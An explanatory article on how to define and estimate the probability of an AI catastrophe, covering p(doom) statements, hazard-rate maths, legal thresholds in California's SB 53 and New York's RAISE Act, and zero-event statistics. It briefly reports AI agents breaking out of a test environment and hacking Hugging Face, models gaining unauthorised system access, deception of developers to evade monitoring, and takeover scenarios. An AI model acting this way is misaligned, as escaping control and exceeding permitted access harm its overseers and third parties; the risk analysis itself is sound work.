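# Choosing thresholds and metrics for AI catastrophic risk when no catastrophe has been observed

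## What a figure for an unprecedented AI catastrophe states

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system causes mass death or harm on a comparable scale, either because people lose control of the system or because somebody uses it as a weapon. None has happened, but researchers, companies, forecasters and lawmakers publish figures for how likely such an event is, how near it is, or how much of the risk society should accept. Insurers and safety engineers usually start from a count of past accidents, but people estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have no such count and must rely on related evidence and judgement. Before using such a figure, a reader has to find out what it refers to, which is often difficult.

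In March 2026, the business school IMD (2026) moved its AI Safety Clock to 23:42, or 18 minutes to midnight. Midnight stands for a "tipping point" at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, the school's term for AI systems that act autonomously without human oversight, could be dangerous for humanity. On 9 September that year, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster, often given without a date or definition.

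In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) asks for forecasts to include an objective measure and a deadline. The AI Safety Clock has neither. On the project's page, *AI Safety Clock*, IMD calls the reading symbolic and says it makes no prediction. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, the clock's founder, Wade, wrote of a potential doomsday and described the first setting, 29 minutes to midnight, as "about halfway there". That fits a sixty-minute dial, on which 18 minutes to midnight is 70% of the way. But this percentage gives neither a probability nor a date. And since midnight marks the point where AI *could* do harm, the clock could reach it without anyone being hurt. To make the clock testable, IMD would have to name an observable event that happens at midnight, then state, for each reading, the probability of that event by a given date.

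Hubinger gave a number, a period and an outcome that anyone would recognise, but the word "could" is again a problem. Taken literally, he gave a probability of more than 10% that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, took him to mean, probably correctly, that AI *will* kill everyone. Anyone checking the forecast in 2036 needs to know which claim he made, because an AI system might gain the ability in 2031 and never use it.

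### The five parts of a risk statement

A complete statement about risk includes an event, its severity, a time period, the conditions under which the statement holds, and the kind of probability used. Coverage of Hubinger's post shows why each part matters, because writers altered several of them within about a week.

The event is what has to happen, and through what cause. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) defines the probability of "x-risk" as the probability of extinction by AI, not of extinction in general, before he discusses any number. This definition still doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports a distinction from The Wall Street Journal between AI that escapes human control and AI that people still control and use to make a lethal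 virus or attack infrastructure. Hubinger did not say whether his figure covers both, but he went on to say that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that he had loss of control in mind.

The definition of the event also includes the unit over which harm is counted, such as a single interaction or a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the chance of harm from a single interaction with an AI system can be tiny while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is large. If, to use invented numbers, each interaction carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of harm and people have a billion interactions a year, the yearly chance is 63%. Both numbers are correct, but a company that wants its product to look safe will prefer the per-interaction figure.

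Severity is the amount of harm. Hubinger put it at the maximum. His colleague Samuel Marks, quoted by Common Dreams, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which includes more events and so should have a higher probability. A December 2024 survey, reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, asked about extinction or extreme disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. This covers a broader event than Hubinger's figure, so the two estimates don't agree, although they appear to. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* distinguishes less severe "crisis risks", which may cost lives, from the end of civilisation. Its author takes the first seriously and doubts the second. Someone can consistently assign a high probability to one and a very low probability to the other.

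The period a figure covers needs a start date and an end date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, had written of "the end of the decade", so Shendruk may have confused the two phrases.

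Conditions are what the speaker assumes about everything else, for example that development continues unpaused. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's post does not contain. That condition limits the number to futures in which safeguards fail to appear, instead of averaging over all futures. Low figures can also depend on unstated conditions. One reader of Hanania remarked that some optimistic forecasts must account for the possibility that governments will ban or curb the technology. Those forecasts are not grounds for leaving AI alone, because the possibility of government action is what made them low.

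Two people can also report the same overall probability of extinction while disagreeing about the conditional probabilities behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years and a 50% chance of extinction if it does. Ben puts these chances at 80% and 12.5%. Leaving other routes to extinction aside, both report 10%. If such a system appears in that period, Ana's estimate rises to 50% and Ben's to 12.5%.

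If we guess at the details Hubinger left out, his full statement might be that, as of 9 September 2026, he thinks there is a more than 10% chance that every human being will have died through the action of AI systems by 9 September 2036, under whatever laws and safeguards come about. Maxwell wrote 10% and GZERO Media wrote "around" 10%, but "above 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

### Frequency and degree of belief

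The fifth part, the kind of probability, causes most of the disagreements. A probability can be a long-run frequency, the share of many similar cases in which the event happened. A forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on about 40% of past days with similar conditions. A probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something given what they know. Someone with a 10% degree of belief in an event expects it about as strongly as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

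The frequency method has no past cases to count for an event that has never happened. A strict frequentist may assign zero probability to anything absent from the data, as Gasiola and colleagues explain, while a Bayesian starts from a prior (the probability held before seeing the evidence) and ends up above zero. Zero is a poor answer because every kind of disaster had a frequency of zero until it first occurred. It also suits a company that assesses its own products, since the company will find fewer harms if it collects less data.

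Data are missing only for the most severe AI harms. Gold notes that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Lesser events occurred in 2026. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* recounts that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists misuse ranging from cyberattacks to bioweapons work. None of these accounts, which run to September, includes a mass-casualty event that anyone attributes to AI, but this depends on which deaths count as caused by AI. IMD credits AI navigation with raising the strike success of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, and people would normally attribute the deaths from those strikes to the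 war rather than the software.

Degree of belief is the only kind of probability that applies directly to an AI catastrophe, though frequencies of other things, such as industrial accidents, can inform it. Critics reply that such a belief may have no basis. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, warns policymakers that these numbers, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast they meet, do not come from a validated model or method. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that people assume these numbers come from a known procedure because most probabilities they meet elsewhere, such as in surgery or opinion polls, do.

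A person's probability estimates can be checked for consistency, so Xataka goes too far in calling the 10% meaningless because it could as well be 90% or 0%. Nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than a disaster that kills at least a billion people, or give a catastrophe within twenty years a lower probability than the same catastrophe within ten. This check can reveal some errors, but only when the estimates are complete enough to compare. Those attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, an AI scientist and Nobel laureate, are not. *The Problem* quotes him at 10% within twenty years and also, in April 2024, at more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no period given. IMD reports his estimate as 10% within thirty years "without strict regulation". He may have changed his mind or rounded differently on different days, but nobody can tell without the missing details. Harford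 reports that Hinton says nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### Converting between periods

Figures for ten, twenty and thirty years need a common unit before anyone can compare them. The usual one is the hazard rate, *h*: the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The probability *P* that the event happens at some point in those *n* years is whatever remains:

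P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

To go from a stated probability to a yearly one, turn the formula round:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% risk over ten years works out to a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, since the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895. Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so his annual rate is at least that high.

| Stated probability | Period | Yearly hazard rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | to the end of 2030 (Shendruk's restatement) | 2.4% |
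| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% |
| 10% | 20 years | 0.53% |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35% |
| 20% | 30 years | 0.74% |
| more than 50% | none given | cannot be calculated |

Mistakenly changing "the next decade" to "by 2030" therefore more than doubles the yearly risk. Dividing the probability by the number of years is accurate enough when the probability is small (10% over ten years is about 1% a year), but not when it is large (50% over ten years is 6.7% a year, not 5%).

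All of this assumes a constant hazard, which is hard to defend for AI. The systems change from year to year, and the people who worry most expect the danger to grow with them. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger rated the risk from today's models as low; he is more concerned about later ones. Common Dreams reports that Coxon said the danger could rise dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research themselves. Better safeguards or a halt to development could instead lower the hazard.

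When the hazard varies, each year gets its own rate and the chances of getting through each year multiply:

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

The same ten-year total can correspond to different risks over the next few years, which matters to a government deciding what to do before its next election. In a hypothetical case, the hazard is 0.19% in the first year and rises by 0.19 percentage points every year, to 1.9% in the tenth. The ten-year total is 10%, but the risk over the first two years is about 0.6%. With a constant hazard and the same total, it would be 2.1%.

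Harford cites forecasts that put the probability of defined harms at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If these are treated as exact values and counted from late 2026 to the end of each year, they imply a risk of about 0.12% a year up to 2030 and 0.23% a year over the following two decades. Both forecasts are upper limits, so the apparent doubling is at most weak evidence that the annual risk is rising.

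### Severity thresholds and risk thresholds

People use "threshold" to mean two different things, and confusing them leads people to argue when they don't disagree. A severity threshold is the amount of harm above which an event counts as a catastrophe, so an analyst needs it before estimating anything. A risk threshold is the highest combination of probability and harm that a developer or a society will accept, and it determines whether the estimated risk is tolerable.

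Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator defines a catastrophe as at least 1,000 deaths and accepts a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000. Analysts estimate that an AI system has a one in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, so it passes. The regulator then lowers the severity threshold to 100 deaths. More events now count, so the estimate rises to one in 50,000 and the system fails, although neither the system nor the accepted probability has changed.

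The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the European Commission has offered no specific method for the calculation. The simplest method is to multiply the two, as Gowers does when he values a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction at more than eight million lives. But multiplying can obscure how severe a harm is. A one-in-ten-billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to less than one expected death, which would rank it below many household products. In Gasiola and colleagues' reading of the Act, severity comes first, and probability is considered only for harms grave enough to matter.

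Hubinger's statement includes a severity threshold, the death of everyone, but no risk threshold, which would be the highest acceptable probability of that outcome. A reader who concludes "stop" from "more than 10%", or "carry on" from "only 1%", is applying their own risk threshold. One commenter under Hanania's post said that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That makes sense only if the highest acceptable probability is far below 2%.

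## Defining the catastrophe that the figure refers to

Hubinger uses the highest possible severity threshold, the death of every human being. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold about 160 million times lower, at 51 people dead or seriously injured. Anyone who reads that "the risk of an AI catastrophe" is 5% needs to know whether the author meant one of these thresholds or one of the many in between.

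### The thresholds in use

SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

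New York's RAISE Act, as amended, sets the threshold at "more than fifty people" dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the amendment on the New York State Senate's website. This is almost word for word the Californian definition. Sources that predate the amendment may give the old threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for example, reported 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, which was correct at the time. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

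AI companies have no common numerical definition of catastrophe. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* that company policies share only a focus on severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which AI abilities need safeguards, and the April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. For comparison, the forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

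Forecasters usually work with bigger disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative with a threshold of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, had separate questions on catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dying within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive). The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which can include outcomes that everybody survives.

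IMD defines midnight without a number, and its wording has changed. At the launch, IMD (2024) described midnight as the point when uncontrolled artificial general intelligence "could inflict significant harm on humanity". IMD (2025) changed this to "could pose serious threats", and in March 2026 it became "could be dangerous for humanity". Posing a threat takes less than inflicting harm, so AI might reach the later versions of midnight sooner. Over the same period, the clock moved from 29 to 18 minutes to midnight. IMD attributes this to developments in AI and its regulation, but a looser definition would also move the clock closer to midnight.

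| Definition | People | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property | one incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property | one incident |
| UK National Risk Register | more than 1,000 dead | tens of billions of pounds | one event |
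| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | not stated |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, as reported by NDTV | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion | five years |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | at least 10% of humanity dead (about 800 million) | none | five years |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | fewer than 5,000 left alive | none | up to 2100 |
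| AI Impacts survey | extinction or comparable disempowerment | none | not stated in this wording |
| IMD, midnight | no number | none | not stated |

Every definition with a money threshold makes it an alternative to the death threshold, but the ratio between the two varies widely. SB 53 sets the thresholds at $1 billion or 50 people, which is $20 million a person. The MIT definition sets them at $100 billion or a million deaths, which is $100,000 a death. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion over five years and killed nobody would meet the MIT definition. The experts in that study put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if no further safeguards appear, but a reader can't tell how much of the 10% is for mass death and how much is for financial damage alone. Asking the experts for a separate probability for each would solve this.

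### What a higher threshold does to the probability

Suppose the probability of an AI event that kills at least *x* people falls in proportion to x^(−a). Statisticians call this a power law, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Raising the threshold from x₁ to x₂ multiplies the probability by

(x₂ / x₁)^(−a)

Raising the threshold from 100 deaths to 1,000,000 multiplies it by 10,000. The probability then falls by a factor of 100 (the square root of 10,000) if the exponent *a* is 0.5, and by a factor of 10,000 if *a* is 1. Two analysts who agree on the chance of an event that kills at least 100 people could therefore differ a hundredfold on the chance of one that kills at least a million, only because they chose different exponents.

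Many thresholds in use are even further apart. The next table applies the same rule, starting from an invented yearly chance of 1 in 100 that an AI event kills at least 50 people.

| Deaths, at least | Yearly chance if *a* = 0.5 | Yearly chance if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 800 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 1.6 billion |

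Forecasters' answers are consistent with both exponents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) gave 9% and 1%. Extinction means roughly ten times as many deaths as the catastrophe threshold, so the experts' answers imply an *a* of about 0.5 and the superforecasters' about 0.95. This calculation is rough because the forecasts cover every cause of disaster and each median comes from a separate question.

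For earthquakes or wars, an analyst can estimate *a* from a list of past events sorted by size. Nobody has such a list for AI disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a deeper problem, which is that nobody has yet imagined many of the harmful events advanced AI could cause. Insurers model total losses by combining how often events happen with how much each one costs, and they can't model the costs without knowing something about what could go wrong. By contrast, a doctor who worries that a new drug will harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and lacks only its probability.

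Even the power law is an assumption. The simplest loss curve that Carpenter and colleagues mention is exponential, which falls much faster than a power law at high death tolls. If the average event killed 100,000 people, a figure invented for illustration, an exponential curve would make a million deaths about 22,000 times less likely than 100 deaths, and 800 million deaths practically impossible.

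There is also little reason to expect the same exponent at every size. A poison doesn't spread from person to person, so very large death tolls from one should be much rarer than small ones. But a hostile AI system that managed to kill 800 million people against resistance might well be able to kill everyone else, in which case extinction would be nearly as likely as the tournament's catastrophe. The overall curve mixes such causes in unknown proportions, so it's unsafe to scale a published probability from one threshold to another. Forecasters have to estimate the probability at each threshold separately.

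### What "caused by AI" means

Deaths in an AI catastrophe will nearly always have other causes. If a group makes a virus with a chatbot's help, the people in the group chose to make it, and somebody sold them the equipment. An analyst can require AI to be the sole cause, a necessary cause (the deaths would not have happened without it), or merely a source of uplift (it made the catastrophe more likely or more harmful).

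Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people is 1% without AI and 1.5% with it, and that every attacker would use AI if it were available. The probability of a catastrophe with AI as the sole cause is zero, since people planned the attack. The uplift is half a percentage point. The probability of an attack in which AI played some part is 1.5%, three times the uplift, and these are the attacks that an incident count would include. A definition that requires AI to be a necessary cause is hard to apply to a particular attack. If AI prevents no attacks, the chance that the attack would not have happened without AI is one in three, and investigators may never find out whether it would have.

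SB 53's test is whether the model would "materially contribute", a phrase the Act does not define. New York's bill originally had a narrower test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. California's wording leaves room for argument about the number of deaths as well as the cause. If an attack would have killed 40 people without a model's help and kills 60 with it, one lawyer could say that the model contributed to 60 deaths, which is above the threshold, and another that it contributed to 20, which is not.

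Uplift must also be measured against a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum considers company frameworks most useful where a model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. But if three companies offer equally helpful models, each can claim zero uplift because removing its model alone would change nothing, even if the three together have made attacks much more likely. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It exempts information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim the exemption on the grounds that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

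SB 53 also excludes other events that most people would call AI catastrophes. Lawful federal government activity doesn't count, so no number of deaths in a lawful US military operation with AI-guided weapons would qualify. Disasters involving models below the computing threshold don't count either, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. However, a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without human supervision counts if it destroys $2 billion of property, even if nobody dies. An estimate of "catastrophic risk under SB 53" could therefore be higher or lower than the chance that AI kills more than 50 people.

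### One incident or a running total

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* records that an early draft of SB 53 set a threshold of more than 100 people for harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The California State Assembly's analysis of the draft gives the same number. The final Act lowers the threshold to more than 50 people but covers only harm from a single incident. If an AI system acting without oversight defrauds 10,000 people of $150,000 each, the total is $1.5 billion. This would probably have counted as one scheme under the draft, but under the Act a developer could argue that it was 10,000 incidents.

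Adding harms up over time also captures those that look negligible per use. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. The same applies to deaths. If a chatbot has 10 billion conversations a year and one in 100 million leads to somebody's death (both numbers are invented), the risk per conversation is 0.000001%. Over a year, about 100 people die, and a total above 50 is practically certain. Under a single-incident rule, the chatbot would never count as causing a catastrophe, because no conversation kills more than one person.

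The EU's AI Act lets companies judge for themselves whether a system in certain sensitive areas poses a significant risk, which gives them some freedom to choose the unit. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient interpretation "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the chatbot, that would mean publishing both the per-conversation and the yearly figure.

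A running total of deaths needs a time limit, and a long limit can cause separate disasters to be counted as one catastrophe. On a natural reading of the tournament's definition, four AI-made epidemics that each killed 3% of humanity within the same five years would together count as a catastrophe, though none would alone.

### Loss of control without deaths

If AI systems took over the world's governments without killing anyone, and people could never switch them off, most respondents to the AI Impacts survey would presumably count this as "permanent and severe disempowerment". It would not count in the tournament, which counts only deaths. Under SB 53, evading control is one of the three ways a model can be involved in a catastrophe, but the law also requires that more than 50 people be hurt or more than $1 billion in property be lost. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary obscures this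 requirement by listing evasion of control beside the 50 deaths, as if either were enough.

In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment before attacking the company, so the episode seems to fit the Act's descriptions of both evading control and an unsupervised cyberattack. It falls well short of a catastrophe, with no reported deaths and no known damage near $1 billion. SB 53 also requires developers to report less serious "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable without an injury if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

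The argument for counting a bloodless takeover as a catastrophe is that people could no longer correct anything that went wrong afterwards, including whatever might later kill them. But disempowerment is harder to measure than deaths, because it comes in degrees and nobody can confirm that it is permanent by the date when a forecast falls due. Gasiola and colleagues face a similar problem with fundamental rights, many of which have no sensible price, and suggest ranking harms instead of measuring them. Ranking would let people say that a permanent takeover is worse than a temporary one, though they would still have to decide where on the list a catastrophe starts. It is better to ask about takeover and extinction separately, because combining them in one question hides this problem and produces a probability that readers can mistake for a forecast of deaths.

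### Could two strangers agree?

A definition is precise enough for a forecast if two strangers, given only its wording and the public record, would agree afterwards on whether the event had happened. The tournament's definition of catastrophe comes close, because the death of a tenth of humanity would be obvious, though people might dispute the cause. Extinction is clear enough, but nobody would be left to judge whether it had happened. The AI Impacts wording is less precise, since the strangers could disagree about "similarly", "permanent" and "severe".

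IMD's midnight fails this test. The launch version defines it as the point when uncontrolled artificial general intelligence "could inflict significant harm on humanity". People may not be able to observe that ability, so the first change is to require harm that has actually happened. We can then replace "significant harm" with the UK register's figure of more than 1,000 deaths. With both changes, midnight is the point when uncontrolled artificial general intelligence has killed more than 1,000 people.

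Observers would also disagree about whether the system was artificial general intelligence, because IMD looks for sophistication, autonomy and the ability to act in the physical world but sets no threshold for any of them. The definition can drop that label and instead require that the system was out of control, meaning that it did something its operators had forbidden or tried to stop.

This still isn't enough. One of IMD's examples of danger is an AI system in control of an energy grid. Imagine that such a system ignores a shutdown command during a heatwave and cuts off a city's electricity. Statisticians estimate that the power cut killed 1,400 people, but the true number could be anywhere from 700 to 2,100. One stranger says that the event has happened and the other says that nobody has proved it. The definition needs a rule for uncertain death tolls, a time limit and somebody to settle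 disputes:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, an AI system takes actions that its operators have forbidden or tried to stop, and more than 1,000 people die who would have lived without those actions. Deaths count if they occur within a year of the first such action. Copies of a system count as the same system. The forecaster publishes the names of a panel of three investigators in advance. The panel decides by majority before the end of 2038 whether the event happened, using its best single estimate of the deaths. If the panel reaches no decision, the event counts as not having happened.

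With this wording, the power cut counts if the panel accepts the estimate of 1,400. The strangers may think the panel got it wrong, but they can agree on what it decided. However, the wording defines a narrower event than the one IMD had in mind. A takeover without deaths doesn't qualify, and neither does a virus that terrorists make with an obedient chatbot, even if it kills millions. Anyone worried about those outcomes has to define them separately and give each its own probability.

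## What the absence of a catastrophe so far can show

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the public has used AI of this kind for nearly four years. Outside war, it has caused no known event that killed more than 1,000 people. This record is only weak evidence that warnings about AI were exaggerated, although it does count against some very high estimates of the risk.

### An upper bound from zero events

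Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. Suppose a surgeon has performed *n* operations without a death, and each carries the same unknown probability *p* of one. The chance of *n* operations in a row without a death is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value they keep is the one that solves

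(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on an event's risk at about 3/n after n trials without the event. After 100 operations without a death, for example, the bound is about 3% per operation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advise surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, and say it applies to samples of more than 30 cases. If each year since ChatGPT's release counts as a trial, AI has had only four without a catastrophe, which is too few for the rule. It would give a bound of 75% a year, whereas the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%.

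This 53% is the highest constant yearly risk that we can't rule out after four years without a catastrophe, not an estimate of the danger. The chance of getting through those four years without one would have been 66% at a yearly risk of 10%, and 96% at a yearly risk of 1%. If Hubinger had made his forecast of just over 1% a year in 2022, the years since then would provide little evidence against it.

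*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is pessimistic and that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose an analyst divides AI catastrophes into bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, finds no cases of any of them in four years, and gives each a bound of 53%. Combining these bounds as if the risks were independent gives 89%. But none of the three occurred in those four years, so the bound for all three together is still 53%.

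### Where Laplace's 17% comes from

People who want a single estimate instead of a bound often use Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that, before any evidence, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

For zero events, the derivation is short. We weight each value of *p* by the chance it gave to *n* clean trials, which is (1 − p)^n, and take the average:

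∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1. It leads to (s + ½)/(n + 1).

After four years with no catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives 1/6, or 17%, for the next year. Jeffreys gives 0.5/5, or 10%. The formula for a constant hazard would turn Laplace's 17% a year into 84% over ten years, but it treats the hazard as known. Here the hazard is uncertain, and each further clean year would lower the estimate, from 1/6 to 1/7 and eventually to 1/15. The chance of getting through all ten years is

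5/6 × 6/7 × … × 14/15 = 5/15

which leaves a 67% chance of at least one catastrophe. The same method with the Jeffreys prior gives 45%.

Publishing 67% as a forecast would frighten people for no good reason. Laplace's prior is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without. Jeffreys' prior adds one imaginary trial, counted as half a catastrophe and half a non-catastrophe. Since no catastrophe has been observed, the numerator in both formulas comes entirely from the imaginary trials. Both priors also put the chance of a catastrophe in ChatGPT's first year at 50%, before anyone had seen how people would use it. The same calculation would give a chess club that opened in November 2022 a 17% chance of killing 1,000 people next year.

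The severity threshold doesn't change the estimate from Laplace's rule either. AI has caused no event with 1,000 deaths, none with a million deaths and no extinction, so the rule assigns each a probability of 17%, although the larger events should be rarer.

Four clean years hardly change a more sensible prior. Suppose one forecaster starts at 1% a year, with a prior worth 99 clean years and one catastrophe. After four real clean years, her estimate is 1/104, or 0.96%. Another starts at 10%, with a prior worth nine clean years and one catastrophe, and ends at 1/14, or 7%. Their estimates were ten times apart and are still more than seven times apart. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) makes the general point that scientists can usually correct a poor prior by collecting more data, but there is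 so little data on extinction and similar events that the prior matters far more than usual. These forecasters have to justify their starting points with evidence other than the clean years, such as base rates for other kinds of event.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using a prior that errs on the high side for safety, because the resulting figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A government that believed the 17% figure might spend its whole safety budget on AI and neglect a more likely epidemic. The paper advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means putting what we know into the prior and showing the full range of uncertainty.

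### Years, releases and start dates

We could also count each model release, rather than each year, as a trial. Suppose developers have released 200 models since ChatGPT, a number invented for illustration. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1.5% per release, which sounds much safer than 53% a year. Laplace's rule gives 0.5% for the next release, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.25%.

| Method | Next year, from 4 clean years | Next ten years, from 4 clean years | Next release, from 200 clean releases | Next 50 releases, from 200 clean releases |
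|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 53% | over 99.9% | 1.5% | 53% |
| Laplace | 17% | 67% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Jeffreys | 10% | 45% | 0.25% | 11% |

Most of this apparent safety comes from stating the risk per smaller unit, as the last column shows. At 50 releases a year, a bound of 1.5% per release compounds to the same 53% a year.

The choice of trial matters more if the pace of releases changes. If developers release 200 models next year, the bound for that year is 95% when each release counts as a trial and 53% when each year does. If they release only ten, the bound based on releases falls to 14%. To choose between these numbers, we would need to know whether the danger grows with the number of models, the number of users, the hours that AI systems run without supervision, or something else, and we can't learn that from four years without a catastrophe.

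Changing the start date also changes the estimate. Counting from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, gives 70 years without a catastrophe instead of four, and Laplace's rule then gives 1/72, or 1.4% a year. The Conversation (2015) published the same 1.4% for nuclear war, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%. Those figures match a calculation that starts with Laplace's prior in 1945 and adds 70 years without nuclear war. The article warns that the 1.4% sounds very exact but depends on assumptions, at least one of which is probably wrong. Having 70 years without a catastrophe in both cases does not show that AI and nuclear war are equally likely to cause a disaster next year.

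### Why earlier models are poor evidence about later ones

These calculations all assume that *p* is the same in every trial, as it is for coin tosses. But the first version of ChatGPT only answered questions in a chat window, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents could break into another company's computers. If a model can't help anyone make a virus, it won't cause an epidemic however many copies its developer releases. A thousand such models would provide almost no evidence about the first model that can.

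A clean record can reveal very little about whether a hazard is changing. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays at 0.1% in one hypothetical world, while in another it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. The chance of four clean years is 99.6% in the first world and 98.5% in the second. A forecaster who began with even odds between the two would put 49.7% on the doubling hazard after four clean years, almost the same as before. But over the following six years, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.6% in the first world and 72% in the second.

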